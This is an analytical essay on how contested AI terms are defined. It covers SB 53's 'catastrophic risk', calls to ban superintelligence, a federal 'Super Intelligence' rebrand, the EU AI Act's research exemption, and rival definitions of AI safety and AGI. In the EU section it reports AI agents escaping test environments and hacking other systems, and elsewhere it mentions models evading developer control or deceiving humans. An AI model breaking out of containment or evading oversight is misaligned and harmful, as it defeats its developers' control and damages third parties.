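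In California, though, confusing the two senses could be expensive. The head of a large AI company might tell reporters that its models pose "no catastrophic risk", meaning that they won't end civilisation, when the company's own tests show that one model could help an amateur release a pathogen that would injure hundreds of people. The statement may be true in the speaker's sense, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence would be hard to use here because the same law requires large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

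Readers can also get the legal definition wrong, which they can correct by reading the law itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the definition as a list of alternatives, in which evading a developer's control is enough by itself. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and mines cryptocurrency on rented servers, with no foreseeable risk of mass injury or huge losses. This would count as a catastrophic risk under the summary but not under the law, which also requires the large-scale harm. The summary also has "50 or more people" where both the law and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly have "more than 50".

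Even the law uses "critical safety incident" in two senses. In the chapter that sets out developers' duties, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as one if it results in death or injury. In the chapter that protects whistleblowers, damage to property is enough. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to destroy a firm's records without hurting anyone, two lawyers could disagree about whether this was a critical safety incident simply because they had read different chapters. The first definition determines what developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days, and the second helps determine which employees the law protects when they report a danger.

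New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would have set a different standard from California's by requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 5% chance of killing a hundred people could be foreseeable and material, as California's definition requires, without being probable. People who agree on the 5% can therefore still disagree about which standard to adopt, because they disagree about how cautious the law should be.

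The legislature expected some of its definitions to become outdated. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or company falls under a definition. The definition of "catastrophic risk" isn't on the list for review. Under that definition, in the law's main chapter, only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk. But the legislature also wrote that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, evidently using the phrase more loosely.

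None of this shows whether a particular model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Researchers would have to test the model, or study what people manage to do with its help.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

Unlike SB 53, which has penalties, a public appeal can use a contested word without obliging anyone to do anything. On 22 October 2025, scientists and other public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

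The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), presenting the campaign on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent by Hardin's definition but not by the introductory paragraph's.

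Some signatories seem to have meant something else by "superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry said it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. By that definition, nobody could ever build it controllably, so the prohibition, which the statement presents as conditional, would be permanent. Signatories also differed over the meaning of "prohibition". Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

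Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and is the statement's best-known critic, was less concerned about the definition of superintelligence than about what a prohibition would involve. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, an online commentary by a signatory, reports that he thought any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had only said that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to prohibiting it until scientists agreed it was safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also feared that enforcing it worldwide would require an organisation with dangerous amounts of power.

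The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement can be useful because it lets people discover how many others share their concern, and that they can work out a policy later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark also disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

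Tegmark is right that a campaign can come before a definition, but a law against child labour has to set an age, and whoever chooses it decides which children may work. By the consequence test, very little depended on the statement's definition in 2025, because no law used it and no developer had to stop doing anything. Someone deciding whether to sign would still have wanted to know what they were endorsing.

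Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, under which a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Its definition covers AI systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

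The word "match" in the bill's summary makes a large difference. If Chen and colleagues are right about current models, the summary appears to cover systems already in use, whereas the statement's definition would not cover a system that merely equalled people. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both omit the word and describe AI that "exceeds" human cognition. Someone who read only these reports could support the bill believing that it would not affect current systems. That belief might be wrong even if the summary did not say "match", because Roll Call adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans.

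One could defend "match" with an argument from a reader's comment on the 2025 statement. The reader argued that once developers had a human-level system, they could make it superhuman just by adding hardware to speed it up or run many copies, so a prohibition should start at AGI. Whether extra hardware would have that effect is an empirical question, and the answer affects what the bill should say but not what its definition covers. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, so the consequences of its wording are hypothetical for now.

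### A new name with the old definition

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Donald Trump gave its key word another meaning. His executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which probably includes spam filters.

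In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter also concludes that the order leaves the legal definition unchanged. Another law firm, Wiley, explains in its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The same federal laws would cover the same technologies if agencies went back to "AI", so the choice between the two names currently makes no difference to developers' legal duties. Civil servants, however, have to rewrite their websites. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October and none on 29 October.

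The order can still create verbal disputes. Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", while Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Since Trump's term covers all AI, Sanders could accept much of what Trump supports, and Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. But they would still disagree if they stopped using the word, because Sanders and Casar would stop companies from building the most capable systems, and Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI.

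The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" covers weak systems as well as strong ones, so a system can qualify without being better than a person at anything. The new name is therefore not an official finding that machines now surpass people, though Trump calls it "a much more accurate term" and the White House says it reflects the rapidly advancing capabilities of AI. Representative Ted Lieu has said that Congress will keep "SI" for models that are close to, or have reached, the "high bar" of superintelligence. He and an official who applies the term to a spam filter can use it differently without disagreeing about any system's abilities. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

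The new term could acquire legal consequences later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Wiley expects this to affect several statutes, including those on federal AI research and technical standards. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable models and substituted it throughout those statutes, ordinary AI systems could drop out of programmes that now include them. If the new definition covered the same systems as the present one, only the name would change.

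Companies may have trouble sooner than that. Wiley warns that federal language could diverge from that of state laws, industry standards and compliance programmes. For example, a supplier might sign a contract promising that its accounting software contains "no Super Intelligence", meaning nothing smarter than a human. If a court read the phrase as the executive branch does, an ordinary fraud detector could put the supplier in breach. Defining the term in the contract would prevent this.

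### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

In Europe, the words at issue are "research" and "testing". Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

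If the Act applies and the companies broke it, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission cannot fine the companies for them under the Act, although other laws, such as those against hacking, could still apply.

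The most relevant exemption seems to be Article 2(8) of the EU's 2024 AI Act. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts an AI model or system on the market or into service, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that phrase more narrowly than everyday English would. It means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that breaks into another organisation's live computers is operating in the real world in the everyday sense, but a company that was trying to keep its agent inside a closed environment was not conducting the kind of test the Act describes.

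The everyday sense of the phrase therefore favours the Commission. However, courts normally follow a law's own definitions, and the definition here favours the companies, so the Commission would probably need a different argument. It could rely on timing, since the exclusion covers only what happens before release. If an escaped agent ran on a model that customers could already use, the company would struggle to describe the test as work on an unreleased one. The companies have a better but still uncertain case if the model was unreleased. The Act also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, and a court might have to decide how that duty fits with the exclusion.

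Someone could think that Article 2(8) clearly protects the companies and still want to change it. Researchers need to be able to run experiments without first meeting rules written for finished products, and a laboratory can't study how agents escape if every attempt breaks the law. But a model that can break out of a test can do damage long before anyone sells it. The EU could keep the exemption for well-contained tests and require companies to report every escape.

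Whatever the law means or ought to say, investigators will have to find out how the agents got out, what they damaged and whether better containment would have stopped them. They will also need to know which models the agents ran on and when the companies released those models, because the legal argument about timing depends on the release dates.

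## Designing a better concept

The EU could rewrite its research exemption, but its drafters would need a way to tell whether the new wording was better. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering, which means assessing a concept by the purposes it serves and then improving, replacing or dropping it. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) was the first volume devoted entirely to the subject. Its introduction adds the task of getting people to adopt the improved concept.

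Philosophers were designing better concepts long before the practice got its current name. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. One of his examples was "fish", which in older usage covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could make many more generalizations that held for all the animals it covered. Carnap asked whether a replacement was similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful for science and simple.

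Sally Haslanger applied the same approach to social categories and gave it a political aim. Her method, ameliorative inquiry, is to ask what people need a concept for and then which concept would best serve that purpose. In a 2000 article, she defined women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodies. She wanted a concept that would help people recognise and fight injustice, and didn't expect it to match the dictionary definition.

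### The procedure

1. State the purposes, and say who will use the concept for them.
2. Find out how people use the word now. Haslanger distinguishes the manifest concept, which people take themselves to apply, from the operative concept, which in fact guides how they apply the word. A school's rules may say that pupils are late if they arrive after the bell, while a teacher marks them late only if they miss the register.
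3. List the candidate concepts, including the present one.
4. Score each candidate against each purpose, using cases that the candidates classify differently.
5. Decide what to do with the word.

Astronomers faced a similar choice when they defined "planet" in 2006. They wanted a concept that would group similar bodies together without departing too far from ordinary usage. The traditional list of nine was the most familiar, but it included Pluto and excluded Eris, a body of almost the same size, for no scientific reason. One draft definition counted any round body that orbits the sun and isn't a moon, which would have given the solar system 12 planets at once and probably dozens later. The astronomers chose a definition that also required a planet to have cleared other bodies from its orbit, which left eight.

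There are several options at the last step:

- Keep the word as it is, if changing it would cost more than the defect does.
- Revise it, as the astronomers did.
- Split it. The philosopher Kevin Scharp thinks the ordinary concept of truth is inconsistent, and proposes two consistent ones for technical work.
- Replace it for some purposes. Physicists measure temperature instead of asking whether things are "warm", though everyone else still asks.
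- Abandon it, as chemists abandoned "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

Burgess and colleagues point out that proposals of this kind are usually meant for particular people in particular circumstances. "We should define AGI as X" is therefore incomplete until somebody says who "we" are and what they want the definition for. The purpose can also be bad. For example, a company might use the procedure to find a concept of "safe" that its products already satisfy.

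### Changing the subject

P.F. Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method didn't answer the questions that led people to philosophy. Someone who is puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and replacing it with a more exact one changes the subject. He compared offering such a replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

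Haslanger's definition of "woman" shows why this matters. A queen who has never suffered subordination isn't a woman by this definition, so a historian using it to count the women who have ruled England would get the wrong answer.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which does many jobs tolerably well, while special jobs need special tools. This is a good answer when the new tool does the job people wanted done. Cappelen's reply is that a topic can survive some change in what a word covers. People discussing planets in 2005 and 2007 were discussing the same topic, even though by 2007 the word no longer covered Pluto. There must be a limit, since redefining "cow" to mean fox wouldn't improve anyone's understanding of cows, but nobody has found an exact one.

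It helps to list the questions people used the old word to ask and check which of them the new concept can still express. Suppose a government asks whether an AI model is safe because it worries about losing control of the model. A developer who defines "safe" as "rarely gives offensive answers" can report excellent results without answering the government's question. The same definition might suit a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils.

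A revised concept can also start new verbal disputes, because some people will keep using the old one. For example, Burgess and colleagues note that if half the participants in a dispute about free will adopt an improved concept of it, the two halves may appear to contradict each other without disagreeing. The obvious precaution is to announce the change and give the new concept its own label, at least until most people have heard of it.

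### When nobody controls the word

A good definition does nothing if people ignore it. If externalists about meaning are right, no individual can change what a word means just by writing an article. Cappelen, one of the main advocates of conceptual engineering, argues that changes in meaning are mostly outside our control.

One reply is that many projects don't need control over the whole language. Astronomers couldn't stop the public from calling Pluto a planet, but they could decide how to classify it in their own catalogues. A legislature can define "frontier model" for one law, and a foundation can define "AI safety" for one fund. Plunkett adds that asking which concepts people ought to use is worthwhile even for those who can't change them, just as political philosophy is worthwhile for people who will never run a government.

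Neither reply helps someone who wants everybody to change how they use a term. That person should also judge a definition by how other people are likely to react to it. If most readers will predictably misunderstand a definition that is ideal on paper, a cruder one may serve the purpose better.

### Three conceptions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, apply conceptual engineering to the phrase that Nadia and Felix were arguing over. They compare three conceptions of the field:

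- The Safety Conception counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception counts only, or mainly, work on catastrophic harms from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, so a project must also use that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

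They think the first is close to the manifest concept. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early agenda, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" of AI systems in general. But the operative concept is often narrower. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. People who work on biased algorithms or privacy often find that others treat their research as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

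The conceptions classify some projects differently:

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using safety-engineering methods to find racial bias in a hiring system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asking whether future AI agents would have reasons to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafting a licensing scheme for the largest models, to prevent a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining a refused loan because the applicant deserves an explanation | No | No | No |

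The last row matters because a critic might think the Safety Conception covers everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it leaves out much ethical work on AI, such as work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, justice for people AI has already harmed, and using AI to improve people's lives.

They judge the candidates by two purposes. A concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research everyone recognises as AI safety, and help reduce the harms AI causes.

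For the first purpose, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making models resist attacks, or for understanding what happens inside them, have no special connection with catastrophe. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in the text they learned from. A concept that includes research on one and excludes research on the other hides this common cause. The Engineering Conception has a similar fault, because it excludes theoretical work that has been central to the field, such as work on power-seeking.

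For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people choose projects solely by how much they expect each one to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult experts on the same basis. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, only projects that use engineering methods count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the last two communities to prevent less harm because they rule out some projects without considering how much harm those projects would prevent.

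They add that researchers can do and check technical work much more easily on systems that already exist. They also argue that under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run nearly the same experiment and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing AI safety. And a company could talk a lot about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the products it sells today.

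They conclude that the Safety Conception is best for both purposes. They recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

### Does the argument favour a broad concept from the start?

The choice of purpose largely determines which concept seems better. The second purpose is to reduce harm from AI, and the Safety Conception defines the field as work that aims to do this. If the purpose were instead to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction, the same reasoning would favour a community that chose projects solely by their expected effect on extinction, and the Safe Scenario would be the one in which money was spent on other things.

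Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that their purpose isn't biased against extinction, because extinction is a harm too. They reply to a similar worry at the end of their argument, saying that in the Safe Scenario work on catastrophic harms would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm the most. They suspect it wouldn't, but they say so in a parenthesis. They don't estimate how much harm either kind of work would prevent, although anyone who puts extinction first will think the answer depends entirely on this.

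That person can also reply that, in practice, a field could adopt the Safe Scenario's definition without adopting its ideal way of choosing projects. Suppose a committee must choose between two projects that cost the same. One will certainly save 100 lives. The other will reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million, which with eight billion people alive means saving 8,000 lives on average. The second is 80 times better by the committee's own standard. But nobody can verify a change of one in a million, and a committee that prefers results it can check will choose the first. If most committees are like this, a broad field will neglect extinction while sincerely trying to reduce as much harm as possible. A separate field with its own money would protect work on extinction.

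The committee is right to distrust a number nobody can check, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini might say. But the true effect could as easily be larger than one in a million as smaller, so ignoring the effect isn't cautious either. Funding some of this work and looking for better evidence seems more reasonable than refusing it or giving it all the funding.

The comparison of scenarios also covers only one community at a time. A city whose fire service ignores burglaries isn't neglecting burglary if it has a police force. Similarly, a narrow AI safety field would do no damage if people in other fields had enough money and influence to deal with bias and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that governments ask "AI safety" experts for advice, so researchers outside the field lose influence. Whether this happens is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between countries.

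The argument from the first purpose is stronger but has a gap. Biologists who study cell division in yeast may be doing cancer research if they hope to learn something about tumours. A cancer charity will ask them to explain the connection, and may reject a similar experiment from a team that can't. This doesn't make cancer research an arbitrary category. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception can likewise count an experiment on a present-day model as AI safety research if there is good reason to think it will help with later models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this requires an extra assumption about how similar future systems will be to present ones. It does, but the assumption is worth stating, because if we learn nothing about future systems from an experiment, it won't help us control them.

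Splitting the term, with "AI safety" for the broad field and "existential safety" for part of it, wouldn't settle the dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument applies to any separate discipline that deals only with existential risks, whatever its label, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. Stated without the words "AI safety", the question is whether the same conferences, teams and funders should deal with both biased hiring systems and loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for sharing conferences, since researchers on both problems use many of the same methods. Their case for sharing a budget is weaker, because it depends on how well committees compare harms that differ enormously in size and certainty.

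### How the word has widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has changed, but does not say what it ought to be. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts related to harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker child. The concept has since expanded horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as adults' behaviour at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as single or unintentional acts.

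Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, which underlies standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that discussions of AI expand this concept horizontally in two ways, to systemic injustices and to existential risks. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider. They also find a vertical expansion, from death, injury and severe psychological damage to emotional wellbeing, which some researchers now want safety tests to cover.

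On this account, people who worry about extinction widened the concept just as much as people who worry about discrimination, so neither side can claim to be defending the original meaning. But this result depends on the baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, taking the phrase's first users as the baseline would show the concept creeping from catastrophe to everyday harms. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields, not only two periods. Treating extinction as a new *kind* of harm is also odd, since killing everyone is a harm to human health. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would be a better example.

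The article illustrates the changes with quotations but doesn't count how often people use each sense, so it can't show how far usage has moved. It is more useful on the effects of a wider concept, which encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and can improve safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use). Because "safe" could now refer to many harms, the developer has to say which ones the argument covers. But the field has also split into factions, and some observers think the word now covers too much. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs.

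Fearnley and Habli also warn that a broad concept makes "safetywashing" easier, because a company can present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini made a similar complaint about the narrow concept. Companies can exploit either concept, so requiring them to state which harm they have reduced and by how much would do more to stop safetywashing than choosing between the two.

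Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), whom Fearnley and Habli quote, think the attention to existential risk may have overshadowed decades of work on making AI systems robust and reliable. They are objecting to what people notice and fund. A wider definition of safety wouldn't necessarily change that, because every conception except the narrowest already includes reliability.

People's use of the labels has also shifted in ways nobody planned. People who worried about extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015, apparently in part to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. The term then attracted researchers with no interest in extinction, so others began to say "AI existential safety". By 2021 "AI alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on existential risk. Yet some researchers now say they work on "alignment" to make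 clear that they don't work on extinction, and leave "safety" to those who do. Britain has also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

This is the problem of control in practice. People chose a broad word to gain allies, the allies changed its meaning, and then the same thing happened to its replacement. A definition of AI safety proposed today will probably last a few years at most, so any document that needs to last longer should state the harms the term is meant to cover.

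### Replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, would rather replace the phrase "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he compares AI to a laptop. People can use a laptop well or badly, but it makes little sense to call laptops themselves safe or unsafe. Ng thinks the danger of AI also lies in how people apply it, so he prefers a phrase that puts the responsibility on people instead of drawing attention to the technology.

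Ng admits that some things aren't like laptops. An aeroplane can be unsafe even with a careful, skilled pilot, because of how its makers built it. So the argument depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, which is a question about AI. The agents that got out of their test environments and hacked other systems look more like faulty aeroplanes, since nobody was using them to attack anyone. Ng was writing in early 2025, well before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed those cases.

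The new label doesn't settle this question, but people can still ask it. Someone who thinks a model could be dangerous in anybody's hands can say that building it would be irresponsible. If Ng replied that no model is dangerous in that way, the two would still disagree, even though both were using his vocabulary.

Ng says openly that the change is meant to reduce the time spent on "science-fiction AI fears" and to speed up AI's benefits. This makes the proposal easy to assess. People who share that purpose have a reason to prefer "responsible AI", but those who think the fears are realistic have a reason to avoid the term, because readers may take it to imply that careful users are enough to make AI safe.

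### Splitting AGI into levels

Proposed definitions of "AGI" also differ in purpose. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) reviews nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both the range of tasks and the level of performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It should not require deployment. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, and it should have several stages instead of a single endpoint.

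The result splits AGI into levels, according to how a system performs on most non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance on most tasks | Definitions of AGI that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas's, on which AGI has already arrived |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most earlier definitions, such as "can do the cognitive tasks people typically do" |
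| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's, on which AGI outperforms people at most valuable work |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can each name a level, and may find that they agree. The scheme rates autonomy separately, which helps when people disagree over whether AGI requires autonomy. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging and thought no system had reached Competent. Those ratings are long out of date, but the definitions of the levels don't depend on them.

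The word "most" can let a system reach a level despite large gaps in its abilities. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults on 60% of cognitive tasks and is hopeless at the other 40%. If "most" means more than half, it is an Exceptional AGI, yet a company that replaced its staff with it would soon find that it couldn't do some of their work. The level also depends on how one counts tasks, since "writing" could be one task or fifty.

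*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, avoids this by reporting a profile instead of a single level. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system and a group of people the same range of unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats. The system in the last example would score very high on some faculties and very low on others, and its profile would show these gaps, which the word "most" can hide.

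The comparison group has changed, though. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so only programmers count for programming. The 2026 profile uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, most of whom can't program. A system could therefore beat the median person on the new test but fall far below the median on the old one. Two people could easily have a verbal dispute about whether a model is "above the human median", even if both had read only Google DeepMind's papers.

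Burnell and colleagues present the profile as a starting point. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and evaluators still have to decide how to combine the results within a faculty. The profile measures only what a system can do, and Burnell and colleagues say that evaluators also need to measure its propensities separately, such as how willing it is to take risks. Even a perfect profile would therefore not show whether the system was dangerous.

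### Replacing AGI with another goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would abandon "AGI". LeCun is one of the co-authors, and the article develops his view that human intelligence is specialised. They want a concept that can guide research, and require it to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They think the existing definitions all fail:

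- Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment that a computer can simulate.
- Definitions based on what humans can do aren't consistent, because they call a narrow range of abilities "general".
- OpenAI's isn't assessable, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks.

The first objection is hasty, since Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top. The second is an objection to the label, and anyone who accepted it could rename the same concept "human-level AI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is mere semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a word defines the goal of a field. They worry that researchers who think of humans as general will aim only to imitate them. That worry is reasonable, but a better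 way to test it is to look at what researchers work on. Some of the best-known systems of the past decade, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't imitate people.

Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

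Measuring how fast a system learns has an advantage over listing skills, because nobody can finish the list. But speed alone doesn't determine which system is better. Suppose one system can learn any of 100 tasks in an hour, and another can learn any of 1,000 tasks in ten hours. To rank them, someone has to decide how much the extra 900 tasks are worth. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define which tasks have "utility" and consider this a side issue, but without a definition SAI doesn't meet their own requirement of a clear measure.

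A new term avoids the old term's history, but it needs to be defined just as carefully. SAI, too, already has two definitions. The abstract requires a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that they can do, while the body of the article says *any* task. A system that could never learn to juggle might meet the first definition but would fail the second.

### Judging the definitions

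*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a way to compare definitions of AGI, not a new definition. The comparison is for purposes of adjudication, so a definition should let independent people decide whether a system has reached AGI, for example because a contract or regulation depends on it. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other purposes would need different criteria. People who only want to talk to each other can tolerate a vague definition, forecasters need one tied to trends they can measure, and regulators who want an early warning should accept some false alarms.

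The framework grades a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it supplies a usable test, requires breadth, makes clear whether autonomy matters, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps the same standard over time. An ungraded audit then records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it.

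| Type of definition | Usable test | Breadth | Clear on autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Can replace most human work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches an educated adult across a full set of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
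| Learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first type of definition could support this claim, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. The fourth type also mentions a well-educated adult but requires the system to match that adult in every area, including long-term memory, where the models fell short. The claim sounds convincing because it applies the fourth type's demanding comparison to a favourable list of tasks.

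This verdict rests on evidence from 2024 and 2025, which later models have made outdated in several respects. The diagnosis of the argument doesn't depend on that evidence, so anyone can apply it to new claims. The grades are less secure because Aguilera Briones chose the criteria and assigned every grade alone, and says independent users still need to test whether they would assign the same ones.

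The last two types receive identical grades, but they measure different things, so the same system could satisfy one and not the other. The framework can rule out poor definitions and show who gains from each of the others, but the parties to a contract would still have to choose between these two. When Microsoft and OpenAI faced a choice of this kind, they replaced the word with a date and a sum of money.

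The grades also conflict with the assessment of Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the definition based on an educated adult because they find it inconsistent. Here it ties for the best results. Both assessments can be correct, because a definition that copies human abilities may be a poor goal for researchers who want to go beyond them but a good standard for a court that needs to know what to compare a system with. People who argue about which definition of AGI is best, without saying what for, can easily end up in a verbal dispute about "best".

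Regulators worried about catastrophe may do better without any of these definitions of AGI. A system could be dangerous despite large gaps in its abilities, such as one that was excellent at hacking but had a poor memory. A rule that applied only to AGI would not cover such a system under any definition that requires breadth. California's law avoids this problem by naming the harms and the model behaviour that could cause them, without requiring a judgement about whether the model is generally intelligent.

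## How the diagnosis goes wrong

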